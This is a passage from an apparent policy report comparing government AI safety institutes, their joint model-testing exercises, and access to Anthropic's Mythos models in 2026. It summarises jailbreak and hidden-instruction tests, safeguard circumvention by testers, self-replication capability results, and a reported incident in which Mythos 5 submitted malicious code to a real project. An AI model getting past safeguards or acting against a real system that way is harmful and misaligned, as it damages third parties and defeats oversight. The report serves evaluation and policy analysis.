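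The same design makes INESIA's spending hard to measure. The Centre for Future Generations could not determine the earlier evaluation centre's funding, and much of INESIA's real cost is salaries and computers that its members would pay for anyway. This keeps the institute cheap and probably makes it harder to abolish than a new agency, but parliament can't easily tell whether France spends €2 million or €20 million a year on frontier risk.

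INESIA includes two scientific laboratories, so its recent papers on testing are to be expected. Getting access to unreleased models is harder, because it has no legal power to demand them. France has its own developer, Mistral AI, but American companies make most of the models that cause the greatest concern. For those, INESIA depends on the developers' goodwill or on whatever the AI Office obtains and can share.

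### China's several bodies

China also uses existing institutions, but more of them are involved and their roles are less clearly divided. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by Elmgren and Guest, reviewed public sources and found several government-linked bodies doing work similar to that of the British and American institutes.

| Body | Ties to the state | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Coalition of existing institutions, with Tsinghua University as its hub | Represents China's AI safety work abroad |
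| Beijing-AISI | Its dean also directs a centre at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research on safety and governance |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Research and tests on frontier risk, and models of its own |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Research institute of the industry and information technology ministry | Standards and product testing |
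| National Internet Emergency Response Center | State cybersecurity centre | Response to cyberattacks |

All of them except CnAISDA existed before 2025. It appeared just before the Paris AI summit in February of that year. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) connects the timing to the international network, which had left China out when it formed. China needed a counterpart to the other institutes. *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, reports that the association hosted an official side event in Paris on 11 February. Its theme, "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application", was broader than safety.

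The association seems to have little organisation behind it, and the testing happens elsewhere. Its official address and phone number are both at Tsinghua, and the word translated as "association" in its Chinese name literally means "network", according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which tested recent models for seven dangers, including cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, deception, and models copying themselves. For each danger the researchers set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line at which development or release should stop. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The researchers could not rule out that most models had also crossed the yellow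 line for biological and chemical risks.

These are the same subjects that UK AISI works on, but the laboratory was more explicit about which results should stop a release. Its cyber finding was out of date nine months later, when Claude Mythos Preview completed a full simulated attack on a company network. Unlike UK AISI, the laboratory also builds its own models, so it has an interest in where the thresholds are set.

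Beijing-AISI is closer to policy. Its dean, Zeng Yi, served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, according to the World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025). In the readiness study that Zeng co-led, Qiao and colleagues call for tests of dangerous capabilities before release where the harm could be irreversible. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another of the study's leaders, also chairs the EU's Scientific Panel, whose alerts can trigger an evaluation by the AI Office. Through him, China's researchers have a personal link to someone with a formal role in Brussels, although China is outside the international network.

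Chinese bodies can get access to models more easily in some ways than most other institutes can. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and China requires companies to put public chatbots through a security assessment before launch. However, those assessments mostly check for forbidden content, so a model that refuses to discuss politics but is very good at hacking could pass. American models are harder to get access to, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China and neither is likely to give a Chinese state laboratory an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

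The testers are also close to the companies. The China Cyberspace Security Association's committee on AI security began with 58 members, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the National Internet Emergency Response Center, according to Gao's *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*. A warning could spread quickly through such a group, but a tester might hesitate to embarrass a company on the same committee.

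### Does China have an equivalent?

In August 2025 Elmgren and Guest added a note to their paper calling CnAISDA China's "official AISI counterpart". In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe its arrival as a pivotal moment for China's handling of frontier AI. AI Frontiers adds that Canada and France, like China, built their institutes from existing centres. Anyone who counts France's INESIA as an institute therefore needs a reason to leave CnAISDA out.

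The best reason is who is in charge. The British and American governments created their institutes as parts of the state, and a French state secretariat steers INESIA. In China, scholars seem to have done much of the work of building the association, as the title of the paper by Singer and colleagues suggests, and they put its headquarters at a university. The government clearly approved, since the association debuted at a summit that a Chinese vice premier attended. But approving a body is a weaker commitment than giving it a budget, a staff and an instruction to report to ministers. Singer and colleagues also expect the association to face "substantial domestic challenges".

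A British official who wants a Chinese counterpart to talk to about evaluations now has one. To judge whether Chinese leaders would hear in time about a dangerous model, it is probably more useful to look at the Shanghai laboratory and the ministry's institutes. It would help to know whether any of them can test an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, and which official gets the result.

### Compared with a dedicated institute

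The table sets each arrangement against UK AISI.

| Arrangement | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can compel a developer to cooperate, and a new government cannot easily abolish it | Fewer testers, slower hiring, less secret intelligence |
| INESIA | Uses existing experts, includes the cybersecurity agency, costs little extra | No team of its own to redirect, no legal right to models |
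| China's bodies | Several teams can check one another, with easy access to Chinese models | No clear lead body, close ties to companies, poor access to American models |

New leaders have already reorganised both the American and the British institutes. The AI Office's powers are harder to change because they are set in law. Amending that law would take the agreement of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states (at least 55% of them, with at least 65% of the EU's population). If European politicians lose interest in AI safety, the office could lose money and staff, but it would still have the right to request access to a model.

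Another weakness of a shared institution would show only in an emergency, when the government may not know which body to ask. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, any government might have wanted to know within a day whether the same thing could happen at home. The choice of whom to ask is obvious in London, but in Paris the question could go to ANSSI or INESIA, and in Beijing to any of four or five bodies, each with part of the answer.

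The most useful next step therefore differs in each place. The AI Office already has most of the powers it needs and should spend any new money on hiring testers, at salaries high enough to attract people from UK AISI. INESIA would gain most from a small permanent staff that its four members could not recall. China could start by naming one body that must report to the leadership when a model crosses a red line.

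## What the institutes have tested and published

Published tests are better evidence of what an institute can do than its budget, legal powers or organisation chart, because producing them requires running a model, measuring it and defending the result. For the smaller institutes, much of this evidence comes from three joint exercises that the international network held between November 2024 and July 2025.

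### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in the weeks before the network's first meeting in San Francisco to see whether three competent teams would get the same score. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), they tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and ability in fourteen languages. None of the benchmarks measured a dangerous ability, and the institutes knew that the mathematics and reading questions were probably too easy.

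The three teams' mathematics scores differed at first. Singapore got 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, although all three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams swapped code and transcripts and found that the scores differed because their software had different ways of picking the final answer out of the model's text and different limits on how much text the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

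On reading comprehension, Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. Nobody had made an error this time, but the Americans had asked the model to reason before answering and had spent longer refining their instructions. A minister shown only the British score would have thought the model clearly weaker than a minister shown only the American one.

The American institute also ran the language test. The model did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English, but all the worked examples were in English. The members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests and designed the next exercise around that idea.

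### The multilingual exercise

The network presented its second exercise in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the work on languages, and Britain led a smaller set of cyber tests.

For the language tests, members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts were designed to get a model to help with violent crime, non-violent crime, or breaches of privacy or copyright, or to trick it into ignoring its safeguards (jailbreaking). Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers, and people at each institute then regraded those in languages they knew.

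In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reported that one of the two models gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Jailbreak prompts were the most effective at getting past them, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of those prompts acceptably. Both models, however, protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

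The AI grader was unreliable in some languages. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. The most common cause was that the AI grader often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

Human graders had problems too. Canada's team, which handled Cantonese, found that some prompts about copyright made no sense under Canadian law. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright there, so a model that helps someone copy it is not helping them infringe copyright.

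In the cyber tests, Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles, and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea translated the material. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the setup but gives no success rates. Its main practical lesson was that agreeing beforehand to use the same testing software, UK AISI's Inspect, avoided much of the troubleshooting that the pilot had needed.

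### The agent exercise of July 2025

Nine of the network's ten members took part in the third exercise, which tested AI agents. The United States did not take part, but the testers used American code for one benchmark. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise as the network's largest so far.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The tests gave each of two models, one closed and one open-weight, 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which included a password. The agent passed a criminal task only if it refused outright.

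The closed model passed 46% of tasks on average and the open-weight model 23%. In the earlier conversation tests, the best-performing categories reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, but a gap this large probably means that safeguards designed for conversation work less well once a model can act.

The pass rates are hard to interpret, because an agent could also fail an innocent task by being unable to do it. In English, this happened in about 30% of the innocent tasks. Incompetence could also make a model look safer. Both models resisted malicious instructions hidden in files better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team suspected that the models couldn't follow the Farsi instructions and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

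Britain led the cyber tests, in which UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on 79 easier puzzles from the Intercode benchmark. They changed one setting at a time to see which ones mattered. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any setting did. Ten attempts at each task gave the testers little more information than five. The models had run into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the test setup may have caused some of the failures.

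The exercise's statistical analysis found that higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt the model labelled E but not the one labelled F. In the summary of findings, the two models are reversed.

Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million gained almost nothing, though Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might behave differently. Within a year, newer models did. Lyptus Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete cyber tasks of about 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. An institute that had based its limits on the weaker models of 2025 would have badly underestimated both.

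### Who ran the models

The table shows which members ran models themselves in the three exercises.

| Exercise | Ran the models | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | One open-weight |
| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Two open-weight |
| Cyber, February 2025 | Britain | One open-weight |
| Fraud and leaks, July 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | One closed and one open-weight, plus others in the variations |
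| Cyber, July 2025 | Britain, EU AI Office, Australia | Two open-weight |

Canada and Kenya are missing from the middle column. Canada's team did translation, grading and analysis and, as a side experiment, ran a small model that filters harmful prompts. Kenya's participants began by grading answers and by July 2025 were writing their own tasks, including ten on fraud.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied the roles of all ten members and found no record that Kenya had run a model. They distinguish deciding what to test from controlling the computers, money and model access that a test needs. Kenya gained some say in what to test, but not control of those resources. The AI Office did the reverse in the cyber tests, running tests that others had designed. People learn something from either role, but a government needs both to repeat a test by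 itself.

Australia ran hacking tests four months before it announced an institute. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, credits researchers from CSIRO's Data61 and several outside groups, including Mileva Security Labs. The team followed a British plan and used public puzzles and downloadable models, which is much easier than building a new test or getting access to an unreleased model.

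Joint tests since then have involved fewer countries. South Korea and Singapore tested three agents on 12 everyday office and customer-service tasks, with nobody attacking the system. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that no agent completed all 12 tasks correctly without leaking data.

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its planned open-weight release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model significantly below the newest frontier models. The Asian institutes seem to be working together on everyday failures, while the British and American institutes work on attacks.

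### The consensus of February 2026

After their December 2025 meeting in San Diego, the network's members wrote down what they agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before running it.
- Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
- Choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is to find the most a model can do or to see how it performs in ordinary use.
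- Check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.
- Describe each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
- State the uncertainty, and make the test resemble real use.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

Much of this is standard scientific practice, but the exercises had shown how easily good teams fall short of it. A report that followed all eight points would also help a government without experts, because it would be much harder to misread.

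The members left five questions open. They did not agree on whether each test should rest on a "risk model", an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm. They also did not settle what to test first when money and staff are short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it.

Members have since tried to answer three of these. Canada addressed publication in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from ISED, the industry department that runs its institute. It favours openness but recommends withholding test questions on weapons and hacking, and successful jailbreaks. France's INESIA advises testers to identify first which decision a test will inform, and to start with quick tests that show whether a longer one is worthwhile. Singapore's paper covers testing complete systems in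 realistic conditions. The papers are sensible, but all three could have been written without testing a dangerous model.

NIST called the consensus "preliminary" and noted that it reflected much of the American center's own work, including its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. The network's July 2026 guide builds on that draft.

The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the network's new initials, NAAIMES, explains only how to run existing tests that software can grade. It doesn't cover agents, attacks on safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and it doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret a result. A team that followed it could run a benchmark properly but would have to learn elsewhere how to build something like Zero Energy or explain the outcome to a minister.

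### What the institutes have published separately

The difference in depth is clearest in the institutes' separate work. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together its first two years of tests, including these results:

- **Cyber.** Models completed about half of apprentice-level tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024.
- **Biology and chemistry.** On more than 280 open-ended biology questions, experts with doctorates scored 38%, and the best models beat that baseline by up to 60%. People without a science background had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus when they used AI than when they used only the internet.
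- **Loss of control.** Success on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. UK AISI found no evidence of models trying to do this unprompted.
- **Safeguards.** UK AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, although one model took 40 times more expert effort than another released six months earlier.

Some of these results needed laboratories, biologists and volunteers as well as programmers. The Asian, Canadian and Australian institutes appear to have published nothing equivalent on biology, chemistry or loss of control. The table compares the published work.

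| Institute | Cyber | Biology, chemistry and loss of control | Models in its published tests | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Own tests, from single puzzles to whole networks | Own tests | Closed models, some before release, and open-weight models | Safeguards, effects on society |
| Singapore | Comments on joint tests | None known | Mostly open-weight, at least one closed | Leaks, fraud, languages, testing of complete systems |
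| South Korea | Translation and analysis for joint tests | None known | Mostly open-weight, at least one closed | Leaks, Korean-language safety |
| Japan | Comparison of results in Japanese and English | None known | Open-weight | Japanese-language safety |
| Australia | Ran joint tests | None known | Open-weight | Mandarin tests, shared guidance |
| Canada | Analysis for joint tests | None known | One small filter model | Farsi and Cantonese, guidance on disclosure |

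The closed model in the Singaporean and Korean tests was not named, and ordinary customer access would have been enough to test it. On the public record, the United Kingdom and the United States test unreleased closed models with their safeguards off, Singapore and South Korea have tested at least one closed model, Japan and Australia have tested open-weight models, and Canada mainly publishes guidance.

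Singapore's institute does the most to involve people outside government. It has published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and the results of a red-teaming challenge in which participants from 14 countries looked for data leaks in English and regional languages. Several of those countries must have no institute, since Asia and the Pacific have only five, so the challenge may have given some of their researchers their first experience of red-teaming.

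### What a country can learn from open-weight models

A country without access to closed models can still download the best open-weight ones, so how late it learns about a new danger depends on how far those models trail the frontier. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lag by matching each open-weight model to the earlier closed model that performed about as well.

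On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. UK AISI puts less weight on the second comparison because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months. Lyptus Research's separate estimate of 5.7 months falls within the newer range of four to seven months, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* judged that the later Kimi K3 results did too.

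A few months matter more when models improve quickly. At the 4.7-month doubling time that Help Net Security reported, the time horizon of frontier models on cyber tasks grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/4.7) over a lag of *L* months:

- With a four-month lag, 2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8
- With a seven-month lag, 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8

If the best open-weight model can complete a one-hour task, the best closed model can probably complete a two- or three-hour task. A country that tested only open-weight models would underestimate what frontier models can do by about that much.

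The next table applies the same lag to two British results.

| What UK AISI found | Closed model tested | Similar open-weight model, if the lag holds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts | April 2026 | August to November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs | November 2026 | March to June 2027 |

These dates illustrate the delay and are not forecasts. UK AISI warned that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump of April 2026. The estimate covers only hacking, so the delay for biology could be quite different.

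UK AISI published its Mythos Preview results in the same month and its Zero Energy results within about three weeks of the test. A government that read them would have had the warning months before its own testers could find the same ability in an open-weight model. By then, anyone could have downloaded the model, and its developer could not have recalled it. UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and a country that waits for results from its own tests of open-weight models gives up most or all of that time.

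Open-weight testing is still worth doing, mainly because it trains people to understand the British results. Safeguards rarely block the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but UK AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Computing is also affordable. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models.

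Testers can learn little from open-weight models about how well OpenAI's or Anthropic's own filters and monitoring work. A country that wants to know whether its citizens can get dangerous help from a closed product has to test that product.

### Unpublished work and language tests

Secrecy distorts a comparison of published tests, as it does the readiness ratings. UK AISI does not publish the details of its most dangerous tests, and little is public about what Japan's institute has learned from its reported joint evaluations with Anthropic. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of tests that rely on non-public information. Published tests are therefore better evidence of what an institute can do than of what it can't.

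Joint papers, by contrast, can overstate a member's ability, because the work may reflect its partners' skill. Singapore ran the main language tests and wrote the grading instructions, and Britain supplied the software and the statistical method for the cyber work. Taking part was good training, but some participants may not have been able to run the exercise themselves.

The smaller institutes' work on languages deserves more credit than a ranking by dangerous-capability tests would give it. Even if UK AISI were the best in the world at measuring hacking, it could still miss that an AI grader was accepting harmful answers in Telugu. Nearly a fifth of the AI grader's verdicts in Japanese were wrong by human standards, and finding the errors required people who could read the answers.

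## Which governments could test the Claude Mythos models in 2026

The best record in 2026 of which governments get a developer's consent to test a closed model comes from Claude Mythos, a series of Anthropic models unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic kept the first three versions off general sale and chose which organisations could use them. If having an AI safety institute brings access, countries with one should have received Mythos sooner than similar countries without one, and the institute itself should have received it. Outside the United States, that happened only in Britain, as far as the public record shows.

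| Version | Release in 2026 | Public bodies outside the United States with reported access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Britain in April, then Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia in June |
| Mythos 5 | June | Britain in July, then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None at launch |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Britain, before release |

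"Access" to Mythos can mean testing the model or using it. UK AISI runs a model against its own tests to measure how dangerous it is. Members of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos, use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. A cybersecurity agency can learn a lot about Mythos by using it this way, but it won't learn what the model could do to a network like The Last Ones unless it tests for that.

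### One foreign tester in April

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 12 large American technology companies and about 40 other organisations. It held the model back from everyone else because it thought a wider release could make large AI-powered cyberattacks more likely. UK AISI published its assessment six days after the announcement. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute had already acted on its findings.

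Around the same time, Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. According to The Decoder, only Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic about the model. ENISA declined to comment, and the Commission did not say whether its AI Office had received access. BSI president Claudia Plattner said the agency had learned how Mythos works from personal discussions with its developers but had not been able to test it (*Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US*, 2026).

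A conversation like that can explain how a model finds flaws, but the listener has to take the developer's word for how often it succeeds. UK AISI measured a success rate itself in a simulated attack, and it knew that the result did not settle whether the model could beat a well-defended network. That limit matters to a government deciding how strongly to warn its hospitals and power companies. UK AISI could also investigate new questions and test a later version.

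Britain's head start was short, though, because it published most of this within a week, and BSI could read the same numbers as everyone else on 13 April.

Eight countries outside the United States had an AI safety institute in April, counting Australia, whose institute was still hiring. Only Britain's was reported to have tested the model. South Korean lawmaker Lee Haemin complained that Britain had got access through its institute while Korea could not join Project Glasswing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"*. Canada did not get the model until June. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had met Anthropic executives in April and told The Logic that he felt confident in the government's safety measures, citing the abilities of the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity centre.

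Japan's wait until June for access is more surprising, because its institute had signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic when the company opened its Tokyo office. On 1 April, a week before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic also named Japan, alongside the United States and Britain, as a country where "early access and technical information sharing" had helped the government form its own view of frontier AI.

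Not even all American agencies had the model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks and power plants, has plenty of technical staff and connections in Washington. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA lacked access two weeks after the launch, while some other agencies were using the model.

### How Singapore managed without the model

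Singapore gave the fullest public account of what a government does when it cannot test a model. Its Ministry of Digital Development and Information, MDDI (2026), told parliament on 5 May that the government did not have Mythos and knew of no local bank that did. "Without direct access, we cannot test the model ourselves," the minister said. Officials relied on published evaluations, threat intelligence, contacts at the major AI companies, and partners who had the model.

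On that basis they acted fairly quickly. The financial regulator called in the heads of the main financial institutions. On the day of the statement, 22 days after UK AISI published its results, the Cyber Security Agency wrote to the boards of all owners of critical information infrastructure, asking them to review their defences. The ministry advised listing every system, installing security updates faster and monitoring continuously. That advice applies whether Mythos succeeds in three attempts out of ten or in six.

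Singapore also formed its own view of the model, which the minister called part of "a continuum rather than a step change". The minister's reasons were that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable cyber abilities and was easier to get, and that open models would probably catch up within months. UK AISI had described a significant leap over earlier models. Both can be true, because a model that is far ahead in April can have rivals by May. UK AISI later estimated that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on hacking, which broadly supports the Singaporean forecast.

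This is good evidence for free-riding, but it tells us little about countries that have neither an AI safety institute nor a capable cybersecurity agency. Singapore has both, and its institute was testing models before Mythos existed, so Singapore had people who could interpret the British results properly.

### The June expansion

On 11 May, South Korea's science ministry made its case to Anthropic for access to Mythos. Officials from the foreign ministry, the intelligence service, the financial regulator and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) took part, as did Kim Myung-joo, the head of the Korean AI Safety Institute. According to Digital Today's *South Korea's ICT ministry eyes access to Anthropic's Mythos*, two obstacles remained: the White House opposed expanding the programme, and Korea had no memorandum with Anthropic.

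On 12 May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Japanese finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would have access to Mythos within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. Since the news came from a member of the American cabinet, Anthropic was probably not deciding alone who could use the model.

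Anthropic widened the release on 2 June, when its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. Each new member first had to meet the company's security requirements. By then, the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Those outside the programme had gone eight weeks without the same help, although they benefited whenever a partner fixed a product they also used.

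In the countries with institutes, the announcements named cybersecurity agencies:

- **Canada.** Access came through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*.
- **South Korea.** The science ministry told Reuters that KISA had joined, alongside major Korean companies.
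- **Japan.** The government and some financial institutions received access, and the National Cybersecurity Office was to work with companies on software fixes, as Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) described.
- **Australia.** The Australian Signals Directorate welcomed the inclusion of the Australian government in Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*.

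Korea is the clearest of these. The head of its institute sat in the meeting, and KISA got the model.

This makes sense because Glasswing existed to fix software, which is a cybersecurity agency's job. An institute may also have got access to the model through one of these agencies. Australia's institute lists the Signals Directorate as a technical partner, and the two would have been free to share what they learned. But an agency that looks for flaws in government code has little reason to test how the model behaves with its safeguards off, or how much it would help an amateur.

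France and Singapore got less access, or at least announced less. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, had taken no public position on Mythos by 29 May, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026). French organisations joined in June, but it is not public whether INESIA or any of its members had the model. Singapore signed a memorandum with Microsoft on 12 June to explore ways of getting frontier models for safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026).

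Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a Financial Times list of 14 countries with new members. Six of them have an AI safety institute: Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and South Korea. The other eight had none at the time: Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The list is weak evidence about government access because it was incomplete and covered companies as well as governments. Still, it suggests that having an institute didn't determine which countries were included, since Singapore has one and isn't on the list.

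Some people doubted that access to Mythos was worth having. Jon Ferguson of the Canadian Internet Registration Authority told BetaKit that Mythos might be clever marketing more than a technological revolution. In France, the member of parliament Patricia Lemoine asked the government whether letting a company under American law scan sensitive systems would hand over the country's weaknesses (Assemblée nationale's *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*). Her worry applies to Glasswing but hardly at all to UK AISI's kind of testing, because a simulated network contains no real secrets. A cautious government might therefore prefer to evaluate the model rather than use it, but in June countries got access by offering to use it.

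### The EU's requests and the export directive

The European Commission spent the spring asking for access to Project Glasswing. On 28 April its spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that it still had none and said that "cybersecurity concerns remain to be addressed". According to ActuIA, Anthropic had briefed the Bank of England on the model but had given the European Central Bank no equivalent briefing. Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA officials, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

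George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks with the EU, wrote to the Commission offering access to a new model and said the company was also contacting member states, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in looking more helpful than Anthropic, but ENISA did later receive several OpenAI models.

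Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and then invited ENISA to join Glasswing. That would have made ENISA the first EU agency with access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that ENISA could not start until the EU had set up a secure way to use the model.

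By June, Anthropic had two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 was the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, available to a smaller group. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that a US export control directive required it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees and those living in the United States. It switched both models off for every customer, including Americans.

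The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic indicated that officials were concerned about a possible way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written case for the order.

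The order exempted no ally, whether or not it had an institute. It cut off Korean agencies and companies that had joined Glasswing ten days earlier, according to *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* (Hong, 2026). They may have kept access to the older Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said its other models remained available. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, saw the episode as a reason to build more AI skills in Australia (*Australia loses access to Anthropic's most advanced AI*, Information Age).

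IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the order was a clumsy safety measure and was not aimed at Europe. On this account, officials used export control, which works by nationality, because it was the only legal tool they had. That is plausible, since Americans lost the models too. But the arrangement that replaced the order deliberately favoured Americans. According to Techzine, when the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, Fable 5 returned to the general public and Mythos 5 went only to approved American organisations.

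ENISA's invitation still stood on 1 July, but the Commission said that it "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and promised to intensify the talks, as MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported. A week later, Singapore's MDDI told parliament that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access to frontier AI, and that Singapore would spread its needs across several providers.

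On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 (AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). ENISA could use the model only for defence and did not have Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. The confirmation came 104 days after the San Francisco meeting. The export order had been in force for 18 of those days, so most of the delay had other causes, including months of negotiation over the terms.

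The AI Office was not the recipient. As in Canada and Korea, the model went to the cybersecurity agency.

UK AISI again got access first. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which the institute published in October 2026, is about a July test in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. Anthropic was supposedly supplying Mythos 5 only to American organisations at the time, so the institute seems to have had an exception. No other foreign government is known to have had one.

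### Britain loses early access and gets it back

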